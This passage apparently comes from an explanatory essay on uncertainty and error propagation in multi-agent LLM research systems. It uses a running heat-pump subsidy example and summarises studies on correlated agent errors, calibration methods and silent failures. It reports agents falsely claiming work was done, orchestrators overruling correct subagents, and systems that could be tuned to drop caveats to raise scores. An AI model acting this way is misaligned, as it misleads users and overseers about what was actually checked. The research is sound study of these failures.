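Some debates had a supervisor that reviewed answers, asked follow-up questions and made the final decision if necessary. This is the closest the study comes to an orchestrator. Supervision reduced switching back and forth between answers but did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents retrieve source material helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions. If this result carries over to orchestrator systems, an orchestrator with a doubtful report would do better to have an agent check the source than to ask for more opinions.

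### When agreement is evidence

In the same study, debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Agents answered the first round alone, so in debates that ended there, they had reached the same answer independently. Easy questions also lead to quick agreement, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, independent agreement is stronger evidence, so an orchestrator that receives matching reports needs to know whether the agents influenced one another.

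*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind MASIF) measured how far communication undermines agreement. The team built 20 agents by combining four small open-weight models, such as Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, with five prompt styles. Groups of these agents answered five sets of questions under five arrangements, and each group's final answer was its most common one. In independent voting, no agent saw another's answer. In a debate, every agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw the answers of those before it. In a tree, answers passed up through layers. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, which most resembles an orchestrator with subagents, only the hub saw the others' answers.

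They then estimated the correlation between the agents' mistakes. It was already 0.35 for two agents that used different models and prompt styles and answered independently. Each of the following factors raised it.

| Factor | Increase in correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.18 |
| Debate | 0.12 |
| Same model | 0.10 |
| Tree | 0.07 |
| Hub and spoke | 0.01 |
| Same prompt style | 0.01 |

The figure for sharing a model is weakly supported, because removing that factor barely changed how well the analysis fitted the data. Prompt style seems to make little difference, which suggests that giving copies of one model different roles doesn't make them independent. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) provides similar evidence. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B with different role prompts gave very similar explanations for their answers to 100 arithmetic problems, with an average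 similarity of 0.888, where 1 means identical in meaning.

A standard formula from statistics shows what such correlations cost. If *n* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Four independent agents would be worth four votes. At the baseline correlation of 0.35, they are worth about 2.0. If they also share a model, they are worth about 1.7, and in a chain on the same model about 1.4. Four matching reports from a chain should therefore reassure an orchestrator only slightly more than one.

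The hub-and-spoke result is encouraging for orchestrator systems, since separate contexts keep subagents from copying one another. But an orchestrator can easily turn its subagents into a chain. If one subagent reports €9,000 and the orchestrator asks another to "confirm that the maximum is €9,000", the second has already seen the first one's answer. A brief that asks for the maximum without mentioning a figure would keep the two reports separate. Even then, both subagents may rely on the same source. The correlations don't include the effect of shared sources, because the experiment's agents answered from the model's own knowledge.

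### Right answers that turn wrong

Huang, Li and colleagues also counted agents that were right when they answered alone and wrong after communicating. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this happened to 32% of the initially correct agents in a chain. In hub and spoke, it happened to 23%, even though only the hub saw other agents' answers before answering. Most of the change therefore probably came from models answering differently on a second attempt, and influence from other agents seems to account for less than 9 of the 32 points.

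Communication did some good in the same comparison. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 55% of initially wrong agents in a chain became right, compared with 25% in hub and spoke. Arithmetic is well suited to this kind of correction because an agent can check another agent's working line by line. It has less to check when the claim is a common misconception or a subsidy figure with no source.

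Vote share can understate accuracy as well as overstate it. When agents answer separately, the wrong ones often scatter over different answers. Suppose five subagents look up the same subsidy, and two report €6,000 while the others report €4,500, €7,200 and €9,000. The leading answer has only 40% of the votes, but no other answer has more than one vote, so it is probably more than 40% likely to be correct. In a chain, a wrong answer can get 80% of the votes simply because later agents adopted it. Keeping agents apart makes their agreement more informative, but the vote share is still not a probability. Averaged over all five sets of questions, the gap between vote share and accuracy was about 18 points for independent voting, 19 for a chain and 15 for debate.

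### Estimating what agreement is worth

To correct for both errors, Huang, Li and colleagues trained a system called CAGE-CAL to estimate the chance that a group's answer is right. For each question, it compares two networks of the same agents, one based on their answers after communicating and the other on their answers alone. Some links between agents reflect who saw whose answer and how often two agents were right or wrong together on similar training questions. Other links join agents that share a model, a prompt style or an answer. The system estimates the probability from both networks and the difference between them.

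CAGE-CAL gave a correct group answer a higher score than an incorrect one 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the plain vote share. Its average calibration error was 5.6 points, compared with 18 for the vote share. Rescaling the vote share reduced its error to 7 points but could hardly improve the ranking, because two groups with the same vote share still received about the same score.

Most of the improvement came from recording which agents had communicated with each other and which tended to fail together. The network of answers after communication reached 81% on its own. Adding the comparison with independent answers raised this by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs, so developers may not need to run every agent twice.

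More worryingly, a language model did no better than a vote count. The researchers gave a model the question and all the agents' answers and asked it to estimate the chance that the leading answer was right. Its ranking was slightly worse than the plain vote share, at about 71% to 72%, and its calibration error was 23 to 24 points. Telling it how the agents had communicated made almost no difference. An orchestrator reading its subagents' reports is in much the same position, though a stronger model might do better than the one tested.

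CAGE-CAL also needs training questions with known answers, and a research task on heat pump subsidies has none. It was tested only on small models and short questions, so it is some way from being useful to a research system. The network of which agent saw what is easier to reuse, because an orchestrator's software already has a record of what went into each brief.

Even if the receiving agent knows exactly how much agreement is worth, the system's accuracy has a limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 frontier models and showed that if a system's answer is always one of its members' answers, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine *β*. For example, suppose three agents are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of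 any two are uncorrelated. If all three agents' errors are fully independent, they are all wrong on an eighth of the questions. But if the number of wrong agents on each question is always odd, they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong.

If all the subagents report €9,000 from the same trade article, an orchestrator that only chooses among their reports will also report €9,000, however carefully it weighs them. An orchestrator isn't limited this way if it can open the ministry's page or send a subagent to find it.

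## What reaches the person who asked

The person who asked about heat pump subsidies now gets a table of four countries and four amounts. The fourth row reads "up to €9,000". They plan around that figure, sign a contract with an installer, and then find out that the ministry pays at most €6,000. Even without the right number, the row could have been more useful if it had marked the figure as uncertain.

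| What the orchestrator passes on | What the fourth row says | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The figure | Up to €9,000 | Trust all four rows or recheck all four |
| The figure and its source | Up to €9,000 (trade article, three years old) | Check this row first |
| The figure, its source and the failed page loads | Up to €9,000 three years ago. The ministry's page would not load, so check the current maximum there | Open the ministry's page |

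The last version sends the person to the page with the answer. They may be able to open it even though the subagent couldn't, since some sites that refuse automated visitors open normally in a browser. The World Bank's site refused automated visitors in the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues.

A general note under the table, such as "amounts may change, please check official sources", is much less useful because it applies equally to all four rows and gives the person no reason to check the fourth one first.

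### Failures that look like answers

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at what failed runs produce. They assembled 12 multi-agent systems, mostly examples that come with popular agent-building software, and ran each at least 20 times, for up to ten minutes per run. They analyzed answer quality mainly in three systems that solve the same tasks. One is built around retrieving documents, one has a planner that hands steps to an executor, and one searches a tree of possible solutions. All of them used small, fast models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct and, if not, what had gone wrong.

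| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% |
| Empty answer | 15.96% |
| Exception (a software error) | 6.38% |
| Timeout | 1.86% |
| Other | 0.54% |

Ma and colleagues classify 75.17% of failures as silent, meaning that the run ended normally with a plausible but unusable answer and no error signal. That figure matches the top two rows of the table to within 0.1 percentage points.

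Some silent failures are easier for a person to spot than others. Nearly two thirds of them are missing or underspecified output, and someone who asks for four subsidies and gets three can see that one is missing. Wrong facts, like the heat pump error, are harder to spot. They make up a little over a quarter of all failures, more than three times the share of exceptions and timeouts combined.

The type of failure also varied by model. GPT-4o-mini tended to state wrong facts confidently, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain. An empty cell in the subsidy table would be annoying, but the person wouldn't base a budget on it, as they might with a wrong figure.

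The 75% figure depends heavily on which model judges the failures. Ma and colleagues later had three more models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b) classify them, using the same categories and the correct answers. The judges often agreed on whether a run had broadly succeeded but disagreed on the type of failure. In one run, the system apologized and explained that its tools could not determine the country it had been asked about. One judge labeled this an empty answer and another a wrong fact. The second label would count the run as a silent failure, although admitting and explaining a failure is about the best a failed run can do for a person relying on the answer.

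The figure also covers bad final answers from any cause, so it doesn't measure the share of subagent failures that go unmentioned. A wrong fact might come from a subagent that hid a problem, an orchestrator that dropped a caveat, or a model that was simply mistaken, and the categories don't separate these.

In one recurring pattern in the study, a correct result was lost between agents. The executor found the right answer and returned it, but the agent responsible for revising the plan kept rejecting it until the run timed out. The person got nothing, even though the answer was in the record. An orchestrator in the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues also rejected a correct result. A subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator misremembered the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." If an orchestrator gives its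 own date in a case like this, the person never learns that the agent that looked it up disagreed.

### Answers written before the work was finished

A final answer can also leave out that some of the research was never completed. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a paper on long research tasks, describes a system running on GPT-5 that searched the live web to answer BrowseComp questions. The orchestrator dispatched 9,016 tasks to subagents. Of these, 634 (7.0%) ended in an error, and 498 (5.5%) were still running when the orchestrator gave its final answer. Only 32 of the errors came from the agents, and most of the rest came from outside service providers.

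Small failure rates per task add up over a whole question. In 806 of the 1,266 questions, every subagent task finished without an error, and the system answered 81.6% of those questions correctly. In the other 460, at least one task had failed or was still running. The overall score was 73.6%, so the system answered about 60% of those 460 correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as more subagents failed, from 76.0% with none to 47.7% with five or more.

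Hard questions probably need more subagents and longer searches, which creates more chances for something to fail. The failures may therefore not have caused all of the drop. A warning would be useful whatever the cause, because someone who knew that part of the research had failed could treat the answer as about 60% likely to be right instead of about 82%. The software already records which tasks failed, so it could add a line like "two of nine searches did not finish" without needing a confidence estimate from any model.

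These accuracy figures don't show whether the final answers mentioned the missing work. BrowseComp questions have short factual answers, so a caveat doesn't raise the score. Some developers even treat caveats as a defect. *MULTILOOP* (2026), which automatically improves the set-up of research agents, counts a long final answer with tables, caveats and explanations as a failure when the task calls for a specific, concise answer. That is reasonable if a program compares the answer with a key, but a system tuned this way could raise its score by learning to leave out the sentence about the ministry's page.

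### What users notice

Users complain about agents that misreport their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of "delegation failures", cases where an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. The taxonomy is based on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and AI coding tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026.

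The first author read posts until there were 15 examples from each community, and the team sorted these 120 into categories. They then had GPT-5.1 search larger and larger samples for failures that didn't fit any category, and reviewed its suggestions by hand until a new sample revealed no new categories. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then applied the categories to all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. In a check against human labels, 95% of the labels it assigned were right on average, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found.

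Misrepresentation accounts for 17.3% of the reported failures. It has four categories:

- Execution misrepresentation (10.3%): the agent gives a false account of what it did. One user learned that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.
- Environment misrepresentation (3.2%): it misstates what exists, such as claiming that a file is there when it isn't.
- Tooling misrepresentation (3.1%): it misstates which tools it has.
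- Reference misrepresentation (0.8%): it cites a source that doesn't contain what it claims.

The heat pump answer doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because nobody claimed to have opened the ministry's page and the magazine article does say €9,000. It fits better under "confidence miscalibration", which includes leaving out caveats and failing to flag assumptions. That category accounts for another 3.6% of reports, and Mittal and colleagues place it in a separate group, with flattery and excessive agreement. None of the 23 categories covers a subagent's failure that the orchestrator doesn't pass on. A user who sees only the final answer could hardly report such a failure, because it would look like an ordinary mistake.

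Reddit posts can't show how common a failure is, so the researchers also surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents. Each person read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories, then said whether they had experienced each failure and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

The failures that participants considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Execution misrepresentation was rated both serious and hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. This is partly because people can only report failures they noticed. For the same reason, the survey probably undercounts well-hidden failures.

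People also fail to recall some failures until prompted. When the researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, people reported having experienced failures in every category. A company that relies on complaints will therefore miss some of the failures its users noticed, as well as all those they didn't notice.

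Participants often said they would respond to misrepresentation by checking the agent's work by hand. One software user now reviews the changes to files before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. This works well for code, because the person can see exactly what changed. The nearest equivalent for a research answer is to open the cited sources. In the heat pump case that wouldn't reveal the error, because the trade article supports the figure and the table doesn't mention the page that failed to load.

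Research on this last hand-off is thin. In a search current to September 2026, Mittal and colleagues looked for benchmarks, surveys, workshops and other signs of active research in each of their categories. Only 20 of the 214 items they found concerned agents working on a user's behalf. Confidence miscalibration had the most items, 23, but none concerned such agents. The researchers stress that their search was incomplete, so they may have missed relevant work.

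In a simple experiment, researchers could make a subagent's source fail on purpose, confirm that the subagent reported the failure, and count how often the final answer mentions it. Neither *MAESTRO* nor the Reddit study does this. Anthropic's warning about orchestrators that summarize a subagent's report implies that caveats can get lost in the summary, but Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens.

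### How people read a plain answer

A missing caveat can mislead the person who asked, because people tend to read an answer without one as confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this with a trivia game. Twenty-five people saw questions about obscure capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

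People relied on both confident openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, but on hedged ones only about 10% of the time. If those rates carried over to the subsidy table, about 90 of 100 people would accept a plain "€9,000" and about 90 would check a hedged one. They probably don't carry over exactly, since someone about to spend thousands of euros has more reason to check than someone playing a game. But the hedge clearly matters, and it works only if the agents keep it in every earlier hand-off.

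In an interactive version of the game, with 50 rounds, new participants saw full answers and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. When hedges always marked wrong answers and confident phrases always marked right ones, people learned to use the wording almost perfectly. For another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. The wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, but this group still chose correctly only 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%. So a few wrong tables with no doubts marked could make people worse at using later answers, even if the system starts marking its doubts properly.

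The study also suggests why an orchestrator might drop a hedge when it writes for a person. Developers often train models with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score replies. Zhou and colleagues tested a public one and found that plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, people also preferred hedged text slightly less often than plain text. The models in the study date from 2023, and training methods have changed since, so this is at best a partial explanation for current systems.

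A follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), found similar behavior in other languages. It gave the same kind of trivia task to bilingual people, 45 for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Kaitlyn Zhou worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. People relied on strongly confident wording 65% of the time on average, well below the earlier figure, with rates ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, possibly because hedges are so common in ordinary Japanese that they carry less of a warning. A caveat that sends an English reader to the ministry's page might not send a Japanese reader there.

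The evidence is mixed on replacing the hedge with a percentage or a colored highlight. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when an AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. An explanation of the system's uncertainty made no detectable difference to their confidence.

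*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on where in an answer to show uncertainty. Marking it on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it once for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relations within an answer also lowered their confidence, but people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and said they relied on the AI more. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

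This would be bad in the heat pump case, because a confidence score beside each row might persuade the person that the system had already done the checking. The fourth subagent's score could easily be high because its article was so clear. Telling the person that the ministry's page did not load would give them a specific reason to open it.

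## Estimating the risk a later agent inherits

Suppose someone asks how much their household would get for a heat pump, and the answer depends on the maximum subsidy and on the income limit for claiming it. The orchestrator sends one subagent to find each. The subsidy report is wrong with probability 0.2 and the income report with probability 0.1. The orchestrator needs both, and it makes a mistake of its own in combining them with probability 0.05. If the three errors are independent, the answer is right with probability

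0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684

The orchestrator's 0.95 confidence in its own step can be perfectly calibrated, because it combines reports correctly 95% of the time, but the person still gets a wrong answer almost a third of the time. The difference comes from inherited risk, the chance that an agent's output is wrong because something it received was wrong. Here it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, more than five times the orchestrator's own 0.05 chance of error. An orchestrator's uncertainty correlates only weakly with that of its subagents, so a developer has to estimate inherited risk separately.

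### Errors that coincide and errors that get caught

The figure of 0.684 depends on independence. If both subagents relied on the same outdated article, their errors would tend to occur together. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula for two steps with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being right and a correlation of *ρ*:

P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The chance that both reports are right is 0.72 + 0.12*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.35, the baseline that Huang, Li and colleagues estimated for agents answering separately, both reports are right 76% of the time and the final answer is right 72% of the time. Correlated errors make agreement between agents weaker evidence that they are right, but they help when the answer needs every report, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Whatever the dependence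 among the three errors, the chance of a right answer lies between 0.65, if no two errors occur in the same run, and 0.80, if the other two errors occur only when the subsidy report is already wrong.

The orchestrator might also catch an error. The table assumes independent errors except in the second row.

| Assumption | Chance the answer is right |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator accepts every report | 0.684 |
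| The same, but the subagents' errors have a correlation of 0.35 | 0.724 |
| It catches and repairs half of the wrong reports | 0.812 |
| It repairs half of the wrong reports and spoils 5% of the right ones | 0.739 |

The last row matters because an orchestrator that overrules its subagents will sometimes overrule a correct one, as happened with the publication year of *A Gathering of Shadows*. In the table's example, overruling a correct subagent just one time in 20 cancels more than half of the gain from checking.

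### A formula for the whole run

*PropUQ-MAS* extends this arithmetic to any arrangement of agents. It has four steps.

1. Draw the run as a graph. Each message or result is a node, and an arrow runs to it from every earlier output that the agent used. If two agents write back and forth, each new message gets its own node, so the graph never loops.
2. Estimate each node's local uncertainty *u*, the chance that the agent errs on its own account. Any of the usual single-agent measures will do.
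3. After each agent has written its output, ask it how far the output relies on each input, from 0 to 1. This number, *α*, stands in for the chance that the agent would accept an error in that input.
4. Work forward through the graph, calculating each node's total risk *r* from the risks *r*ₚ of its inputs:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) ∏ (1 − *α*ₚ*r*ₚ)

With *α* = 1 for both reports, the risk in the worked case is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1 − 0.684 = 0.316. With *α* = 0.5 it is 0.188, matching the row where the orchestrator repairs half of the errors. Each calculation uses only the immediate inputs, so the software can attach a risk to every message as it appears. An orchestrator could then act on a risky report before using it.

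One example comes from a school arithmetic problem about four painters who each worked three eighths of a day, every day for three weeks. The right answer is 189 hours per painter. A "code" agent found it, but a "math" agent and a "science" agent both divided by four and got 47.25. A fourth agent, the summarizer, followed the two wrong ones, reporting acceptance scores of 0.9 for each of them and 0.3 for the code agent. Its own uncertainty was 0.10. The three specialists had risks of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, so the formula gives

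1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469

This is a much better warning than 0.10, though it still rates the wrong answer as slightly more likely right than wrong.

The formula assumes that one accepted error is enough to make the output wrong. That holds for the household's subsidy, which needs both facts, but not for subagents who answer the same question. Suppose one report with a risk of 0.2 reaches an orchestrator with a local uncertainty of 0.05. The formula gives 0.24. If two more subagents independently report the same figure with the same risk, it gives 0.51. Their agreement should have lowered the risk, but the formula treats each extra report as another possible source of error.

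Shared causes create a similar problem. If the orchestrator's brief is wrong with probability 0.1, and four subagents follow it without adding errors of their own, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.1. The formula gives 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34 because it treats the four reports as independent. *PropUQ-MAS* acknowledges that the independence assumptions can fail, for example when misleading context makes an agent both more error-prone and more accepting.

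### How much the formula helps

The experiments used groups of four agents running on small open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. The agents answered school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), and wrote short programs (MBPP-Plus). Some groups worked in a chain, and some exchanged messages as equals. In others, three specialists worked separately and a summarizer wrote the answer. This hierarchical arrangement is the closest to an orchestrator with subagents. The measure of local uncertainty was either the agent's stated confidence or the probability the model had assigned to its own text.

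The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The formula raised AUROC for final answers by a median of 7.3% over the local measures alone. In the hierarchical arrangement, average AUROC over the 18 combinations in the main results rose from 0.61 to 0.66, but the formula lowered it in two of them. With the largest Qwen3 model working in a chain, the formula lowered AUROC on arithmetic from 0.715 to 0.677 when token probabilities supplied the local estimate.

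A second measure was how quickly accuracy rises as a developer discards the riskiest answers. The median gain was 41%, but many starting values were close to zero, which inflates percentages. In one case, a rise from 0.045 to 0.209, on a scale where 1 is ideal, counts as a gain of 361%.

The acceptance scores contributed little. When the researchers set every *α* to 1, AUROC fell by no more than 0.015 in eight of nine comparisons and by 0.044 in the other. This is surprising because the scores did track how often agents repeated the error in a wrong input, from 5% of cases in the lowest score band to 97% in the highest. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting the risk of earlier messages.

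### Earlier methods for a single agent

Two earlier methods carry uncertainty along the steps of one agent's run. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties *U* of the *N* steps with a weighted root mean square:

*U*(run) = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*Wᵢ Uᵢ*)² )

Squaring makes a bad step stand out. With equal weights, steps at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 have an ordinary average of 0.25 and a root mean square of 0.36. The weight *W* is larger when a step strays from the question or when a tool's output doesn't match what the agent tried to do. Zhao and colleagues trained a small statistical model on hand-labeled steps to set the weights.

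This would probably help in the heat pump case, since an error page is a poor match for a request for the current subsidy. The gains varied a lot, though. With Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, AUROC was 0.787 with trained weights and 0.584 with equal weights. With GPT-4o on another set of multi-step questions, trained weights made no real difference (0.778 against 0.782). The output is also just a score, so 0.36 doesn't mean a 36% chance of error.

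Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a step into a part that belongs to the step and a part it inherits. For two steps *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ the split is

*H*(*Y*₂) = *H*(*Y*₂ | *Y*₁) + *I*(*Y*₂; *Y*₁)

where *H* is entropy, *H*(*Y*₂ | *Y*₁) is the uncertainty that remains once the first step is settled, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that the first step determines about the second. Suppose a subagent is equally likely to open the ministry's page or the trade article, and then copies out the figure it finds. Once it has chosen a page, there is no uncertainty left about the figure. Over many runs, though, it reports €6,000 half the time and €9,000 the other half, so the total entropy is 0.69, all of it inherited from the choice of page.

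Measuring the inherited risk exactly would mean following every alternative at every step, which comes to 100,000 paths for ten alternatives and five steps. Duan and colleagues instead run the task ten times, drawing ten candidate outputs at each step and following one. This takes about 500 outputs for a five-step run. They estimate the inherited risk from how closely the candidates at earlier steps resemble the one the agent followed. If the candidates at a step are all alike, the method treats that choice as settled.

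The method compares candidates by their spelling, so it works better for some steps than others. Two search queries that mean the same thing can be worded very differently, while "the maximum is €9,000" and "the maximum is €6,000" differ by one character.

On tasks that involve using a Linux computer, the method's AUROC averaged 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven ordinary measures averaged over the steps. Leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC by 4 to 7 points. After the first few steps, most of the estimated uncertainty was inherited, so a measure based only on the last step would miss most of it.

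Neither method was designed for an agent that receives several reports at once. *PropUQ-MAS* includes a direct comparison on medical questions, with four copies of Qwen3-8B in a chain. Duan and colleagues' method scored 0.650, below the 0.754 from the last agent's token probabilities alone, while the formula scored 0.842. The repeated sampling also took 11.3 seconds per question, compared with 1.3 for the formula. A rival team adapted and ran Duan and colleagues' method for this comparison, outside the single-agent setting it was built for.

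### When rejecting a report is the mistake

In the formula, an orchestrator that rejects a report (*α* = 0) inherits no risk from it, even if the report was correct. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a trained model that can represent the risk of rejecting a correct report.

They work with log-odds, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), because these can be added. The orchestrator starts with log-odds *b* based on its own uncertainty, and each report adds an adjustment:

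log-odds(orchestrator wrong) = *b* + Σ [(1 − *r*ₚ) *δ*₀ + *r*ₚ *δ*₁]

Here *δ*₀ is the effect of the exchange if the report was right, *δ*₁ is its effect if the report was wrong, and *r*ₚ is the estimated chance that the report was wrong. A small network trained on runs with known answers predicts both effects from the text of the question, the report and the orchestrator's response.

For example, suppose the orchestrator has a local risk of 0.1 and has rejected a subagent's report. Suppose also that the rejection adds 2 to the orchestrator's log-odds of error if the report was right, and subtracts 1 if it was wrong. If the report had a 30% chance of being wrong, the orchestrator's risk rises to 0.25. If that chance was 80%, the risk falls to 0.07, because the orchestrator was probably right to reject the report. In *PropUQ-MAS*, by contrast, a riskier report can never lower the orchestrator's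 risk.

The experiments used even smaller models, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In 46 of 54 comparisons on arithmetic and medical questions, the trained model did better than one that saw only the last agent's text and uncertainty. In chains of agents, carrying risk forward from earlier steps added about 0.024 to AUROC compared with using only the previous agent's local risk.

The explanation for the gains is less certain than the gains themselves. The researchers separately gave the trained model correct labels for which reports were right and wrong, then swapped the labels. In the hierarchy, rankings were better by 0.28 with the swapped labels, so the model's two effects can't have meant "right report" and "wrong report" as intended. Extra training aligned the effects with those meanings but left the accuracy of the risk estimates almost unchanged.

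The method also works only after the orchestrator has answered, because it needs the response as input. It can be used to decide whether to rerun a task or send it to a person, but it can't stop the orchestrator from using a bad report.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

As with ten steps at 90% each, calibrated confidences for the individual steps aren't enough to calculate the chance that the whole run succeeds. Multiplying them is correct only if each step's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the earlier steps succeeded. An exact calculation multiplies the chances that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. For example, if the subagents' errors have a correlation of 0.35, the income report is right 90% of the time overall but 95% of the time when the subsidy report is right. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or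 about 0.72.

These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate over long runs. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, only 12% of runs are free of errors after 20 steps. A developer with 500 labeled runs would then have about 61 error-free runs for estimating the next step's success rate.

Errors in real runs seem to cluster. Lin and colleagues tested two models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where an agent acts and sees the results. For both models, a step was more likely to succeed if the run had started without errors. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the step success rates underestimated the chance that every step so far had succeeded. In chains of ordinary questions, they found a small effect in only one of four conditions.

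If the product of an agent's stated confidences is much too high, positively correlated errors can't be the cause, because they make the product too low. The stated confidences need checking for overconfidence.

Multiplying the success rates of steps is also inaccurate when agents repair their mistakes. A subagent that can't open one page but finds the same figure on another has failed a step and still completed its task. The multiplication becomes exact if a developer counts a step as successful whenever the run can still be rescued. But then nobody can tell during the run whether a step succeeded, because that depends on what is still possible.

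### What the usual scores hide

Both multi-agent studies evaluated their risk estimates by how well they rank answers. Ranking measures such as AUROC don't change if every estimate is ten times too low. An orchestrator that checks only reports with an estimated risk above 10% would then skip a report with a true risk of 30%, because its estimated risk would be 3%. So the studies don't establish that answers with an estimated risk of 0.316 are wrong 31.6% of the time.

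In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey show how much AUROC can miss. They adjusted agents' stated confidence on a set of customer service tasks to better match the success rate. This changed AUROC by only 0.3 standard errors, but it changed a proper score by 43 standard errors. A proper score is one that is best on average when the agent states its true chance of success.

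The Brier score, a common proper score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If 30% of reports are wrong, stating a risk of 0.3 for each report gives a score of 0.21, while stating 0.03 gives 0.28.

Average calibration error has the opposite weakness, since it can fall sharply while a score gets little better at separating successes from failures. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, 2026) trained a simple model to predict whether an agent's run would succeed. It uses 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how they change between steps and how unsteady they are within a step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the agent's stated confidence had a calibration error of 66 points, and the model's predictions had an error of 3. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to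 0.64. The model had probably learned mostly how seldom the agent succeeds, which corrects the average without showing which answers to trust. On a set of simpler factual questions, it also raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75.

Pooling the stages of a run can also hide calibration errors. Suppose agents state 60% confidence both early and late in their runs, but runs succeed 80% of the time from the early point and 40% from the late one. With equal numbers of early and late estimates, the average success rate is 60%, so the agents look perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues therefore require calibration at each stage separately.

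Results also depend on which runs a study includes. In a simulated online shop, Raghu and colleagues found that scoring only the finished runs excluded 47% of the sample. The excluded runs had reached the step limit and were about three times as long as the finished ones. Confidence estimates are least reliable on long runs. An orchestrator also often has to answer while some of its subagents are still working.

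### Local estimates worth passing on

No formula can recover a doubt that the local estimate missed. Suppose the orchestrator and all four subagents behind the subsidy table each have a local uncertainty of 0.05, including the subagent that relied on the old trade article. The formula gives the table a risk of 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. If the article's figure has a 60% chance of being out of date, the true risk is 0.67, and the calculation doesn't show that the extra risk comes from the fourth row.

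The results of Ganguly and colleagues show how much the risk estimate depends on the local signal. The scores are AUROCs for the largest model they tested, in the hierarchical arrangement. "Formula" is their own implementation of the *PropUQ-MAS* rule, and "trained model" is their method.

| Questions | Local signal | Last agent alone | Formula | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.563 | 0.784 |
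| Arithmetic | Probability of the text | 0.749 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| Arithmetic | Entropy of the tokens | 0.783 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
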